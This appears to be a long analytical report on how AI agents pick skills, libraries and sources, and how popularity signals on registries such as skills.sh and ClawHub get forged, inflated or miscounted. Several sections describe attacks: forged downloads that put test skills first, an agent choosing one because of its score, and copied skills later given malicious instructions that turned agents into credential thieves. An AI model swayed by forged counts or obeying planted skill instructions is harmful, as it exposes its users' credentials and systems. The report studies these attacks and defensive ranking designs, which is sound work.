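By chance, the 12 most cited papers would have received 15.6% of each model's citations, but they received between 23% and 30%, depending on the model. Preferences were similar across models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.65, and models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same one. The models preferred papers on core methods and theory to papers on applications.

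The result depended on the limit of ten citations. When Alemohammad and colleagues removed the limit in a pilot, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favourites. An agent that installs a single skill for a task faces a much tighter limit, so even a mild shared preference could determine most of its choices.

Eight human experts chose from the same lists for 53 of the pieces, and their combined choices resembled random selection. This is some evidence that the models' favourites aren't just the papers any competent reader would pick. But one expert made most of the choices, and the combined choices of people with different tastes will look more evenly spread than a single model's. Even the best combination of models still had 55% of the average model's excess overlap between reference lists.

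This strongly supports the third view, that agents agree because they share leanings, since the experiment included no popularity signal. But the leaning may itself come from past popularity, because models may have learned from millions of papers what highly cited work sounds like. Rewording the abstracts hardly changed the preferences of the model the researchers retested, so it wasn't recognising exact phrases, but Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether it had absorbed a citation consensus or formed its own judgement.

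They also ran the task for 12 rounds with eight of the models, adding the papers that the models wrote to the pool each time. By the last round, the real papers made up a twelfth of the pool but received 15.6% of citations. A real paper that appeared on a list then had a 63% chance of being cited on average, up from 33%, because it faced fewer rivals of the kind the models preferred. The strength of the models' preference did not change. However, being cited never made a paper more likely to appear on later lists, and the models were never retrained on the new papers. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a fixed preference as AI-written work fills a literature, but it does not test the full feedback loop.

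### How concentrated AI search is

Most people see AI citations in search answers, and several studies have measured how few websites those answers rely on. They usually use the Gini coefficient, as in the music experiment, and a higher value means fewer sites get most of the citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) and *Don't Measure Once* (2026) give figures for some of the same systems.

| AI search system | Gini in *Synthetic Sources?* | Gini in *Don't Measure Once* |
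|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | n/a | 0.78 |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Copilot | 0.49 | n/a |

The two studies disagree about whether ChatGPT's or Gemini's citations are more concentrated, so the questions asked and the counting method affect the result about as much as the choice of system. In *Synthetic Sources?*, 25 sites received 28% to 32% of the citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and 16% of those from Copilot.

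A high Gini coefficient doesn't show that a feedback loop caused the concentration. Some sites cover more subjects than others, and search companies may favor sites they own. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found a coefficient of 0.90 for AI answers from the Chinese search engine Baidu and 0.50 for Google's answers in Chinese. One site received 27% of Baidu's citations. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Baidu's AI system Wenxin gave 24% of its citations to sites that Baidu owns, 13.7 times the study's baseline. ByteDance's system Doubao showed a similar pattern with ByteDance's sites.

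Even within one country, some AI search engines concentrate their citations much less than others. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that the top site received 28.6% of citations in the Doubao app but about 5% in the DeepSeek app. By the study's concentration index, Doubao's citations were about as concentrated as if they were split evenly among 11 sites, and DeepSeek's among 100.

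It is more useful to compare AI search with the search engines it replaces. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that AI search spreads attention a little more widely than Google or Bing. But a single AI answer mentions only 4.3 pages on average, compared with 10.3 on a first page of ordinary results, so a page that would appear eighth on Google may get no exposure in an AI answer.

Research agents have a more direct link to popularity counts. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined reports from Asta, an agent that searches the academic database Semantic Scholar and writes a summary with 20 to 40 references. The reports drew heavily on a small set of journals, though some concentration is natural because the study covers only ten queries, all about science studies. The study cites a description of the database's search as emphasising "highly-cited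 papers with recent publication dates". If researchers copy such references into their own papers, the citation counts rise and the search favours the same works again. This loop requires no retraining, so it could close as soon as the new papers enter the database.

### The slow loop through training data

The slowest loop runs through model training. An agent builds a program with library A, the program ends up in a public repository, and a developer trains the next model on that repository. A then appears slightly more often in the new model's training data, and the model may choose it more readily. The table groups the steps in this loop by how much evidence supports each.

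| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' choices enter public text and code | Agents contribute code to real projects, mostly using libraries that are already common | Measured |
| AI systems read text that other AI systems wrote | *Synthetic Sources?* found probable AI text among the pages that AI search cites | Measured for search, inferred for training |
| Repeated mentions in training change a model's choices | Extra training text made a model choose one service more often in the *BiasBusters* experiment | Measured in one small model |
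| A model's leanings decide what agents choose | Coding agents and citing models show strong favourites when nobody names an option | Measured |
| One generation's choices shift the next generation's | No direct evidence | Conjecture |

*Synthetic Sources?* ran the pages that AI search engines cited through a detector for AI-written text. It flagged 12% of the pages from Reddit, 4% of those from a large archive of medical papers, and all 62 from one environmental site. These figures are estimates because detectors make mistakes, but AI systems evidently already use some AI-written pages as sources. Some of those pages have probably also entered training data.

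The conjectured link would close the loop, but it requires agents' choices to be common enough in the training data to affect later models, and developers may filter or reweight that data before they use it. There is also some evidence that popularity doesn't fully determine what models choose. Claude models moved from Prisma to the newer Drizzle between one version and the next, which wouldn't have happened if they simply learned to repeat the most common choice. Training data contains bug reports, benchmarks and arguments about which library to use, so a model can learn reasons for choosing a library as well as how often each one is chosen.

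Repositories seldom record whether a person compared three libraries or an agent picked its usual one, so the next model trained on repositories can't easily distinguish the two. Readers of the skills.sh totals have the same problem.

### What delay does to correction

Delay affects lasting error less than one might expect. Suppose 10,000 public projects handle PDF files, 80% with library A and 20% with library B. B recently became the better library, and 80% of developers who test both now choose it. Another 10,000 projects appear each year. Some developers test both libraries, and the rest let an agent choose. The table shows B's share of all projects after three years.

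| How agents choose | One developer in five tests | Half of developers test |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to all projects so far | 35% | 50% |
| In proportion to all projects at the last yearly retraining | 32% | 47% |
| Always the more common library at the last retraining | 17% | 35% |

With yearly retraining, B loses only about three percentage points compared with a record that updates instantly. The number of developers who test and the steepness of the agents' response matter far more. If agents always choose the more common library, B never overtakes A in either column. In this model, delay affects how quickly the shares change but not their final values.

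A delay before models learn about tools can help when both tools are new. On a live leaderboard, two early installs can start a cascade towards the worse tool. If a thousand teams try the tools before any model has learned about either, their choices can't influence each other through training. If each team's test is right 70% of the time, the majority would almost certainly favour the better tool, and the next model would learn from that majority. This resembles Banerjee's suggestion of stopping the first few people from seeing what others chose. It fails if the teams' agents all run on one model, because their choices would then mostly repeat that model's first guess.

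Delay does the most harm when somebody finds a serious fault. A registry can hide a dangerous skill within minutes, but a model that learned to prefer a library will keep choosing it until the model's developer releases a replacement, unless the agent looks up current information or its operator adds an instruction. Delay also holds back good new tools. A library released after the training cut-off is missing from the model's memory, so agents have to find it through search, where it starts with no installs, stars or citations.

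## Forged, automated and miscounted popularity

Publishers sometimes install their own skills to climb the ranking, build servers download packages millions of times, and a skill can display stars that people gave to something else. The calculations so far counted every install as someone's choice of that skill. When that is wrong, a leaderboard can mislead agents even where the feedback loop would have corrected an honest mistake.

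### Installs made to climb the ranking

People tried to inflate their install counts within days of the launch of skills.sh, according to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. Vercel responded with an AI agent that periodically searches the raw install events for unusual patterns. When it flags a source, it reports the evidence and suggests a penalty, from scaling down the count to removing the source from the leaderboard. A person confirms or dismisses the report, and the site applies each confirmed penalty automatically from then on.

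The first two columns of the table summarise Vercel's five checks. The last column is conjecture about how honest agents could trigger them.

| Check | What looks like gaming | How honest agents could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Installs arrive evenly around the clock | Agents work through the night |
| Installs per user | The ratio is far above the average | One developer runs many agents, each on a fresh machine |
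| Links between sources | Several repositories surge at the same moment | Agents setting up similar projects install the same group of skills |
| Technical fingerprints | Identical software connects from changing addresses | Cloud agents run identical software on rented servers |
| Outside mentions | Installs rise without any posts or tutorials | Agents find the skill through search or the leaderboard |

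The timing check is the easiest to question. Vercel expects real installs to follow "human rhythms", with quiet nights and spikes after a tweet. Suppose people install a skill ten times as often in the busiest hour as in the quietest, while agents install it at a steady rate. If agents account for half of all installs, the busiest hour has about 2.4 times as many as the quietest. If they account for 90%, it has about 1.2 times as many, which is close to the flat pattern that Vercel treats as suspicious. A forger can also schedule fake installs for office hours to imitate the human pattern.

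The checks may also have less data than Vercel's account implies. If skills.sh doesn't keep connection fingerprints after each hourly count, as its privacy notice suggests, the agent can't compare them over several days to catch a slow forgery.

Two tests on ClawHub suggest that forged counts can attract real users. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, raised the download count of a harmless test skill to over 4,000. Developers in seven countries then downloaded it, The Stack reported. In a larger test, described in *Hijacking trust*, the security company Silverfort forged enough downloads to put its own test skill first in its category. The skill then ran about 3,900 times in six days. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's report in March 2026.

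Those 3,900 runs could have come from far fewer users. Neither test included a matching skill without forged downloads, and some people might have installed the skills anyway.

Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and a calendar. The agent picked the test skill and explained that it had the highest score. Telling an agent to ignore download counts wouldn't fully protect it, because forged downloads would still affect ClawHub's score, which combines how well a skill matches the search with how many downloads it has.

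Some inflated counts involve no deception. In a forum thread, *Will migrating Agent Skills to a new repository on skills.sh reset install stats?*, a publisher who had moved nine skills to a new repository asked colleagues to install them so the skills would appear on the leaderboard. The colleagues' installs were real, but they don't measure how the skills compare with the alternatives.

### Popularity earned by something else

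A skill can also display popularity it never earned. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in 2026 the security company AIR submitted a harmless test skill to a repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it a few days later, which gave the new skill about 360 times the star threshold in the find-skills text.

AIR, which is launching its own skill marketplace, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has independently confirmed this figure. The company also advertised the skill on Instagram, so it's unclear from the test how many installs came from the stars.

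Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, has reported larger cases involving real attackers. In a press release, Zenity (2026) describes a malicious skill that went undetected for several months, gaining more than 250,000 installs and reaching the top 150 of a popular registry. Zenity doesn't explain in the release where the installs came from. In its later funding announcement, it put the same figure under a heading about "250,000 Machines", although one machine can install a skill more than once.

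A second case involved copies of skills from Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the history of their counts:

- On July 5, 2026, skills.sh first showed installs for the copied family, including 2,264 for one skill.
- On July 11, the family was eighth on the site's 24-hour trending list, and six of its skills had 46,600 installs between them.
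- By August 2, the family's total had passed 1.7 million.

The skills were unchanged copies of the originals until July 11, when the attacker added malicious instructions. Installs before that date were of harmless skills, but they stayed in the total and made the malicious versions look established.

The 1.7 million figure counts installs, not victims. It is the sum of several skills' install counts, and some of those skills referred agents to others in the family, so one machine could add several installs. Individual skills showed totals of nearly 300,000. If the same machines installed the whole set, there were fewer than 300,000 machines, and fewer still if any installed a skill more than once. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* also distinguishes downloads from victims, and notes that Zenity's research also promotes the company's product.

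The family closely matched one of Vercel's warning signs, a new skill from an unknown repository that enters the top ten without any trace elsewhere. The attacker had created the publishing organisation only nine days before the family ranked eighth. Yet Zenity Labs found the family still trending on August 1. Vercel's agent may have missed it, or a reviewer may have dismissed the warning. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

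### Downloads that don't measure use

A count can also mislead when nobody is trying to cheat. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are available through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Amplifying's *npm downloads*, Claude Code's weekly downloads fell from about 13 million to 8 million after late April 2026. Anthropic had begun recommending other ways to install it, which npm doesn't count.

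Amplifying concludes that installs had moved elsewhere and use hadn't fallen. This is an inference, because Amplifying has no data on installs made outside npm, but the timing supports it. By early June, npm downloads had recovered to 11.8 million a week.

Codex's daily downloads jumped from about a million to between 13 and 46 million for one week, then fell straight back. Amplifying attributes the jump to automated traffic around a new release.

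An agent that compared Claude Code and Codex by weekly npm downloads would have seen Claude Code ahead by about two to one in mid-April, then Codex ahead by about sixteen to one in Codex's peak week. This reversal does not show that developers had switched products.

The same products can also rank in opposite orders depending on what is counted. *ADK Arena* (2026) collected figures for 51 frameworks for building agents. Qwen Agent had nearly five times as many stars as Anthropic's framework (16,200 to 3,300), but Anthropic's had nearly 300 times as many monthly downloads (103.8 million to about 360,000). *ADK Arena* explains that many packages depend on Anthropic's framework, so developers often download it along with another package. The paper also attributes the high download counts of some newer frameworks partly to automated build systems.

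Copies can make a skill look less popular than it is. *Agent Skills* found that 46.3% of the listings on skills.sh shared a name with at least one other listing. If ten people publish the same skill and each copy gets 300 installs, the skill has 3,000 in total, but no copy reaches the preferred minimum of 1,000 in find-skills. Vercel merges counts when one owner's skill appears under different names or repositories, but its description of this merging doesn't mention copies by different owners. In the forum thread about the nine migrated skills, the creator of skills.sh agreed to merge the old and new counts by hand as a "one time favor".

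Install counts also rarely show when users are dissatisfied. ClawHub doesn't lower a skill's count when a user uninstalls it, so someone who deletes a skill after one failed invoice adds as much to the total as someone who uses it every day.

### One false vote and sixty-nine false stars

False early popularity might matter little if later users ignore it. The best-known test, *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), ran for five months on a site where people share news and vote on each other's comments. The researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one extra positive vote, one negative vote, or no added vote.

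In one experiment, a single fake upvote on a comment made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote it and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect because other users corrected them. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that a later experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts also found that one random vote could have a large effect.

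But the effect varied by subject. According to MIT News, positive votes led to herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics or information technology. The average result may therefore not apply to software.

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) identified 622 newly listed Python packages with public GitHub repositories and randomly chose 100 to receive extra stars. Acquaintances starred all 100, and the researchers also bought 50 stars each for 25 of them. The median number of stars rose from 0 to 20 for the packages without bought stars and to 69 for those with them. Over the following months, neither group had significantly more downloads than the packages left alone.

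In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues used a script to download each of 4,823 packages 100 times, which raised the median count from about 20 to about 100. The gap between these packages and 19,142 others then stayed at 72 to 75 downloads for four months, so the false downloads didn't attract real ones at the median. The averages are much less informative because a few very popular packages dominate them, and they can't rule out a large effect on a small number of packages.

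A larger study, *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024), did find a short-lived benefit from fake stars. It searched GitHub's public records for groups of accounts that starred repositories in suspicious ways. Among repositories with fake-star campaigns, 1% more fake stars in one month was associated with 0.07% more real stars in the next, compared with 0.36% for 1% more real stars. After two months, the association between fake stars and new real stars turned slightly negative. This doesn't prove that fake stars caused the later decline, since developers who buy stars may also neglect their projects.

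### Why people may ignore stars that a rule accepts

Shen and colleagues suggest that developers have good reason to look beyond stars. A bad package can break their software or expose it to attackers, and they can check its documentation and how actively people maintain it. Fake stars also sell for as little as ten cents each, so an informed developer may give stars little weight. Voting for a comment has no such consequences, which could explain why a single false vote had more effect than dozens of false stars.

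Developers may also never have seen the false numbers. Few people visit the page of a package with 20 downloads, and the official download figures are in a separate public database that developers would have to check. Voters on the news site, by contrast, were already reading the comments whose ratings the researchers had changed.

Position is probably another part of the explanation. Shen and colleagues deliberately added too few stars to put a package on GitHub's trending page. Silverfort's forged downloads moved its skill to the top of its category, where people and agents looking for that kind of skill would see it first. Forged popularity may therefore work mainly by getting an option noticed, and less by persuading people with a high count.

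An agent that applied the find-skills minimum of 100 stars as a fixed threshold would have treated a package with 69 stars the same as one with none, so it would also have shown no effect in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Buying another 31 stars, for about three dollars at the lowest price, would have changed its answer.

A developer might find it odd that a week-old project had exactly 100 stars from new accounts. An agent could notice this too, but the instructions in find-skills don't include checking when the stars arrived or who gave them. Shen and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with coding agents, but nobody has done so yet. It would need to include totals above and below any threshold in the agents' instructions.

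### Forging past 1,000 installs

The effect of a forgery on agents that follow the 1,000-install rule depends on what they do once a skill qualifies. The following example makes these assumptions:

- An attacker publishes a PDF skill that has 125 real installs. This was the average for document skills in the February 2026 data in *Agent Skills*, when the directory was still new.
- The only rival is a better skill with 25,000 installs.
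- As in the earlier threshold example, agents make 100 choices a day, applying the rule in 95 of them and ignoring the counts in the other five.
- When agents compare the skills on merit, they choose the attacker's skill 20% of the time.
- Nobody detects the forgery.

Before the forgery, the attacker's skill gets one real install a day, always from an agent that ignores the counts. This rate is plausible, since *From Anatomy to Smells* found that fewer than half of the English-language skills on skills.sh had at least ten downloads a week. At that rate, the skill would take 875 days to reach 1,000.

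The attacker forges the missing 875 installs. On skills.sh, a few machines could eventually supply them, because the site counts repeated installs. On ClawHub, which counts unique users, the attacker would need 875 accounts.

| How agents choose between qualifying skills | Real installs per day | Extra real installs in 90 days | Days until the skill has 1,000 real installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On merit | 20 | 1,710 | 44 |
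| On merit and install counts, with GPT-4.1's steepness (γ = 0.739) | about 3 | about 190 | about 290 |
| Always the higher count | 1 | 0 | 875 |

Forging installs gains the attacker the most when agents judge on merit. These agents prefer the rival four times out of five, but before the forgery, the threshold kept them from considering the attacker's skill at all. If they had compared every skill on merit from the start, the attacker's skill would already have been getting 20 installs a day, and forging installs would have gained the attacker nothing.

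If agents always choose the skill with the higher count, the attacker has to forge nearly 24,900 installs to overtake the rival. The attacker's skill would then get 96 installs a day and the rival four, so it would keep its lead without more forged installs.

Honest developers have an even stronger incentive to cheat in the merit case. In the earlier example, crossing the threshold raised the better skill's installs from four a day to 80. If its developer forged installs, that would help users find a better skill. But if many developers did it, 1,000 installs would no longer distinguish a widely used skill from a new one.

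Speed of detection also matters. Suppose Vercel discovers the forgery after 50 days and removes all 875 false installs. If agents choose on merit, the skill has gained 1,000 real installs by then and still qualifies, with 1,125 after the removal. The false popularity has become real, as it did for most songs when Salganik and Watts reversed a music chart. In the middle row of the table, the skill would have only about 280 real installs after 50 days, so removing the forged ones would put it back below the threshold.

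## Which ranking designs can keep popularity tied to quality

The earlier sections identify four quantities that a registry could try to change, and no single remedy improves all of them. They are how steeply choices rise with the count (γ), the share of agents that choose independently (a), the correlation between agents that share a model (ρ), and the share of counts that are forged.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence so far |
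|---|---|---|
| Hide or delay the counts | γ falls to zero while agents can't see them | Agents and people choosing songs |
| Show the counts but shuffle the list | Lowers γ | Agents and people choosing songs |
| Give newcomers random places | Raises a | People rating jokes, and simulations |
| Have some agents choose before they see others' choices | Raises a | Theory |
| Steer some users to untried tools | Raises a | Theory |
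| Rank by outcomes | Replaces the count with a measure of quality | Agents on test tasks, without a feedback loop |
| Label installs and count each operator once | Limits forged and repeated counts | Partly in use, effect unmeasured |

Of the two smaller remedies discussed earlier, replacing sales text with factual fields helped agents avoid inadequate tools, and letting agents assess more songs reduced herding but did not end it.

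### Hiding the counts, or delaying them

In the music experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, hiding the popularity counts kept parallel groups of agents in close agreement. Shuffling the list helped much less, reducing mean divergence between groups by about 39% compared with sorted lists. Even with shuffled lists, for 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

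Permanently hiding the counts discards useful information. In the cascade example with two PDF tools, an agent that never sees other agents' choices is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 24.7% for an agent in a long line of copiers. Delaying the release of the counts avoids most of this loss. If the first 101 agents choose without counts, they make about five more mistakes in total than if they had copied. If their tests are independent, the majority choice that later agents see is wrong in only about one in 77,000 cases.

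Delaying the display of install counts can also keep the better tool from getting stuck far behind. In the earlier example with γ = 2 and a = 0.1, this was likely to happen to B unless it started with more than about 46% of installs. If the counts stay hidden for the first 100 installs and 80% of agents prefer B, it is almost certain to be above that share when they appear.

This works only if the two tools start together. A newcomer facing a rival with 40,000 installs needs some of those installs to stop counting. In the version of the example where followers choose in proportion to the counts and a = 0.1, if old installs gradually fade so that the count covers about 10,000 installs, B overtakes A after about 97,000 more installs, compared with about 650 million without fading. Fading doesn't help when γ is high enough to create a trap. It also makes forgery easier, since an attacker has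 fewer real installs to outnumber.

Economic theory also supports delaying other public information. *Anti transparency* (2023) shows that people who choose in the long run never do worse if a planner delays a noisy public signal. A registry with one rough test result might therefore do better to withhold it until agents have made some choices of their own.

Hidden counts also give agents a reason to test. *Crowd Learning without Herding* (Glazer, Kremer and Perry, 2018) studies people who can rely on a planner's information about earlier choices or investigate for themselves. It finds that the best policy balances hiding and revealing, and notes that this is harder when people understand the policy. For example, if a registry usually publishes counts soon after a tool does well, agents could take a missing count as bad news.

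### Random places for newcomers

In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) proposed a remedy for web search that leaves most of the ranking alone. The search engine puts pages that none of its monitored users have visited into a separate pool and shuffles them. It then fills each place in the results in turn, using a page from the pool with probability r and the most popular remaining page otherwise.

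Pandey and colleagues recommend reserving 10% of places (r = 10%) for unseen pages, or about one in a page of ten results, starting from first or second place. Starting from second protects the top result, which people often expect to stay the same. In their simulations, reserving these places for unseen pages worked better than promoting pages at random, because a page that is already known gains little from a boost, even if it is good.

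In a small 45-day live test, 962 volunteers visited a site of jokes and quotations that claimed to list them from funniest to least funny. One group saw a strict popularity ranking, while the other saw new items inserted just below 20th place. The share of votes that said "funny" was about 60% higher in the second group. Because the test used a fixed position, it supports promoting new items in general more than random placement.

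A joke is also easier to judge than a skill. An agent that follows the find-skills text may skip a newcomer in fourth place because it has only three installs. Random placement therefore also requires a change to the rule, such as exempting promoted skills from the 1,000-install minimum or hiding their counts. The pool would need a different definition too. Pandey and colleagues' search engine monitors only a tenth of its users, so a page gets about ten visits on average before it leaves the pool, whereas a registry that counts every install would remove a skill after the first one.

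The simulations suggest that the benefit of randomness depends on traffic. When the average page got 1,000 visits a day, randomness was unnecessary, though it did little harm. With very few visits, popularity rankings failed badly. Newcomers also gained more when pages lasted longer, because fewer new pages competed for the promoted places. That competition is a problem for skill registries. ClawHub gained about 350 listings a day between March and June 2026. Relative to its size, that is about four times the rate of new pages in Pandey and colleagues' main simulation.

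Filling a place at random also helps attackers, because someone who publishes a hundred copies of a malicious skill gets a hundred entries in the draw. A registry could allow one entry per verified publisher and promote only skills that pass a security scan, but ClawHub's scanners often disagree, so this reduces the risk without removing it.

### Agents that choose blind

Another way to raise the independent share is to have some agents choose without seeing what others did. In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2002) analysed a policy of making some people decide early, so that their choices reveal what they privately know. Sgroi considered both a planner who cares about everyone and a firm whose product may be valuable or worthless. The analysis also suggests that firms use promotional offers to get people to try a product before a herd forms around something else.

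Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, calculated how few people need to ignore earlier choices to keep a crowd from settling on the wrong option. In their model, the t-th person follows only their own signal with probability c/t, and everyone else reasons correctly from all the earlier choices. People know these probabilities but can't tell who ignored the earlier choices.

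If private tests are right 70% of the time, the formula gives c as about 24. The first 23 agents all choose blind, the 240th has a 10% chance of doing so, and the 24,000th has a 0.1% chance. Only about 200 of the first 40,000 agents choose blind. The chance that agent t makes a mistake falls to about 7/t, or roughly one in 5,600 for the 40,000th agent. These figures are approximate because the theorem describes the long run.

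Blind choices correct the crowd because they contradict it more often when it is wrong. When a cascade has formed on the worse tool, 70% of the blind agents visibly choose the other one, compared with only 30% when it has formed on the better tool. A rational agent that sees many exceptions can therefore conclude that the crowd is probably wrong.

The blind agents must ignore the crowd completely. Peres and colleagues describe earlier work showing that wrong cascades can last even if people give extra weight to their own information, so telling agents to "trust your own test a little more" might not be enough.

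Nobody has tested this remedy on agents, and it would work poorly with an ordinary leaderboard, where 200 blind installs are easy to miss in a total of 40,000. In the earlier examples without rational followers, between 22.5% and 62.5% of agents had to choose independently before a better tool could rise from second place. Publishing blind installs as a separate figure would make a small number of them far more useful.

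The agents that go first also give up whatever they could have learned from others. A registry could spread this loss across agents by choosing at random which ones are blind for each task. It should also choose agents that run on different models, so that their choices are less correlated.

### Steering a few users to untried tools

A platform can also choose who explores. In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) asked how a platform that sees everyone's results can persuade people who care only about their own results to try an unknown option.

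In their example, the first option has a fixed value somewhere between −1 and 5, and the second has one between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first person takes the first option. If the platform publishes the result, the second person tries the other option only if the first is worth less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries it. Full transparency therefore leaves everyone with the worse option about 21% of the time.

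Suppose the platform instead keeps the result private and recommends the second option whenever the first is worth less than 1. A person who gets this recommendation knows only that the first option is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average, so they lose nothing on average by following it. The second option is now tried one time in three. The platform can ask the next few people to try it even when the first option is worth more than 1, because the recommendation may also mean that the platform has already found the second option to be better.

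Kremer and colleagues proved that the number of explorers has a fixed limit, however many people follow. The average loss per person therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of people. If the platform can pay people to explore, it should spend the whole budget on the second person. As a real example of steering, the paper cites a Waze cofounder's acknowledgment that the navigation app sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route.

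*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) studies a platform that learns about a new product over time. Under the best policy, the platform sometimes recommends the product to random users before there is evidence that it is good. It does this rarely at first, then more often, and stops if no such evidence appears.

The registry has to limit how often it recommends unconfirmed skills at first, because agents need a reason to trust its recommendations. Suppose a new skill has a 40% chance of being good, an agent should try it only if that chance is at least 50%, and the registry's own test confirms a quarter of good skills and no bad ones. Of 100 new skills, the test confirms 10, and the registry recommends these to every agent. Of the other 90, 30 are good. If the registry recommends each of the 90 to a third of agents, the average agent gets 40 recommendations,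 20 of them for good skills, which just meets the 50% threshold. If the registry recommended unconfirmed skills more often, a sensible agent would ignore its advice.

Che and Hörner also apply this limit to Pandey and colleagues' random shuffling, which must stay infrequent for searchers to trust the results. Some agents may be less skeptical. An agent that follows find-skills literally is easy to steer, which makes both exploration and abuse of the registry's power easier.

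A registry might not use this power for its users' benefit. *Steering the Herd* (2025) models both a planner that wants people to choose well and one that wants them to choose a particular option. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, give conditions under which a monopolist profits from recommendations that reduce welfare. Even a well-meaning platform disadvantages some people to benefit others, according to *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a TSE interview with Hörner. A registry could publish its steering rule and limit exploration to tasks where failure does little harm and is easy to reverse.

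Both theories also assume that the platform has data on how each trial went. skills.sh records only installs, so sending 2% of agents to a newcomer would add 2% to the independent share but do little else.

### Ranking by what happened after the install

Outcome-based signals record whether a tool worked. They can come from real tasks, published tests or how long users keep a tool. Their main practical limit is the number of trials.

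Suppose an established skill succeeds on 80% of tasks and a newcomer on 85%. A standard formula gives the number of trials each tool needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.80, n is about 900. A registry that sends 2% of choices to the newcomer therefore needs about 45,000 choices. The table also shows how long this takes in a category with 100 choices a day.

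| Success rates | Trials per tool | Choices needed at 2% | Time at 100 choices a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 70% | about 32 | 1,600 | 16 days |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 | 9,800 | 14 weeks |
| 85% and 80% | about 900 | 45,000 | 15 months |
| 81% and 80% | about 24,600 | 1.2 million | 34 years |

Outcome data can expose a bad tool quickly, but it can't rank many tools that are nearly equal. Users lose little, though, by choosing the slightly worse of two similar tools.

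Exploration is also easy to justify when failures are harmless. If the newcomer succeeds only 75% of the time, 900 trials cause about 45 more failures than the established tool would have. But a skill that steals passwords can do serious damage in a single trial. In Che and Hörner's model, a platform's own research can replace some exploration by users, which is safer. A registry could run new skills on test tasks in an isolated environment before any user sees them.

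The registry's own tests would also need fewer tasks, because it could run both tools on each one. If the newcomer alone succeeds on 10% of tasks, the established tool alone succeeds on 5%, and they have the same result on the rest, about 470 shared tasks would be enough. At 20 cents a run, testing a newcomer would cost about $94 if the registry already has the established tool's results. Testing 350 newcomers a day would cost about $33,000 daily. The registry could spend much less by starting with ten tasks and continuing only with the newcomers that do well.

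### Registries and tests that measure outcomes

Several projects from 2026 already measure outcomes. *SkillTester* (2026) describes a public service that runs tasks with and without a skill, checks whether the agent used the skill, and separately tests the skill's security. The runs without the skill matter because a capable agent may succeed without help.

*SkillsVote* (2026) builds test tasks from skills. Each task comes with instructions, a reproducible environment and a program that checks the result. The system then runs real agents on the tasks and records their success rates and costs. It doesn't make tasks for skills that depend on personal preference, the open world or special hardware. A task built from one skill may also favor that skill, so to compare A and B fairly, a registry would have to run both on the same invoices, including scanned ones.

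*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), which covers 87 tasks, provides the best evidence that such data could improve agents' choices. Ranking skills by relevance didn't fully reflect how useful they were. Reordering the candidates by how well they supported a task's operations raised the success rate of the first choice in all three agent set-ups tested. The study didn't feed agents' choices back into the ranking, so it doesn't show what would happen over thousands of installs.

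The same skill was also more useful in some set-ups than in others, so one success rate may not apply to every agent. Separate rates for three set-ups would require about three times as many trials, but they would show whether a skill's good results came from only one model.

Forge is a planned system for managing skills that would rank them by observed use instead of installs. It would add comparisons of effectiveness once there is enough evidence. The first goal is to record exactly which release an agent loaded and what happened afterward. Observed use is still a popularity signal, but it would exclude skills that agents install and never open.

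skills.sh could start with retention. According to Mintlify, its command-line tool already sends an event when someone uses it to remove a skill. The event doesn't identify the machine, so the site could compare only total removals with total installs. Agents may also leave useless skills in place because removing them takes an extra step.

The tool's `skills use` command, documented in *@skills*, also lets an agent try a skill without installing it. If agents tried skills this way and installed only those that worked, each install would be stronger evidence of quality.

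### Forged outcomes

An attacker can need fewer false outcome reports from users than false installs to manipulate a ranking. Suppose a skill has 900 honest reports, of which 720 are successes. Adding 300 false successes raises its success rate from 80% to 85%, enough to match the better skill in the earlier example. The attacker in the previous section needed 875 false installs just to reach the find-skills threshold.

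Results are harder to forge when the registry controls the test. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studies reputation among agents and assumes that the environment checks every result, so agents don't have to trust each other's reports. Under that assumption, each observation is reliable and the only difficulty is collecting enough of them. Checking results this way suits tasks with a definite answer, such as extracting a table, better than tasks such as writing a pleasant email.

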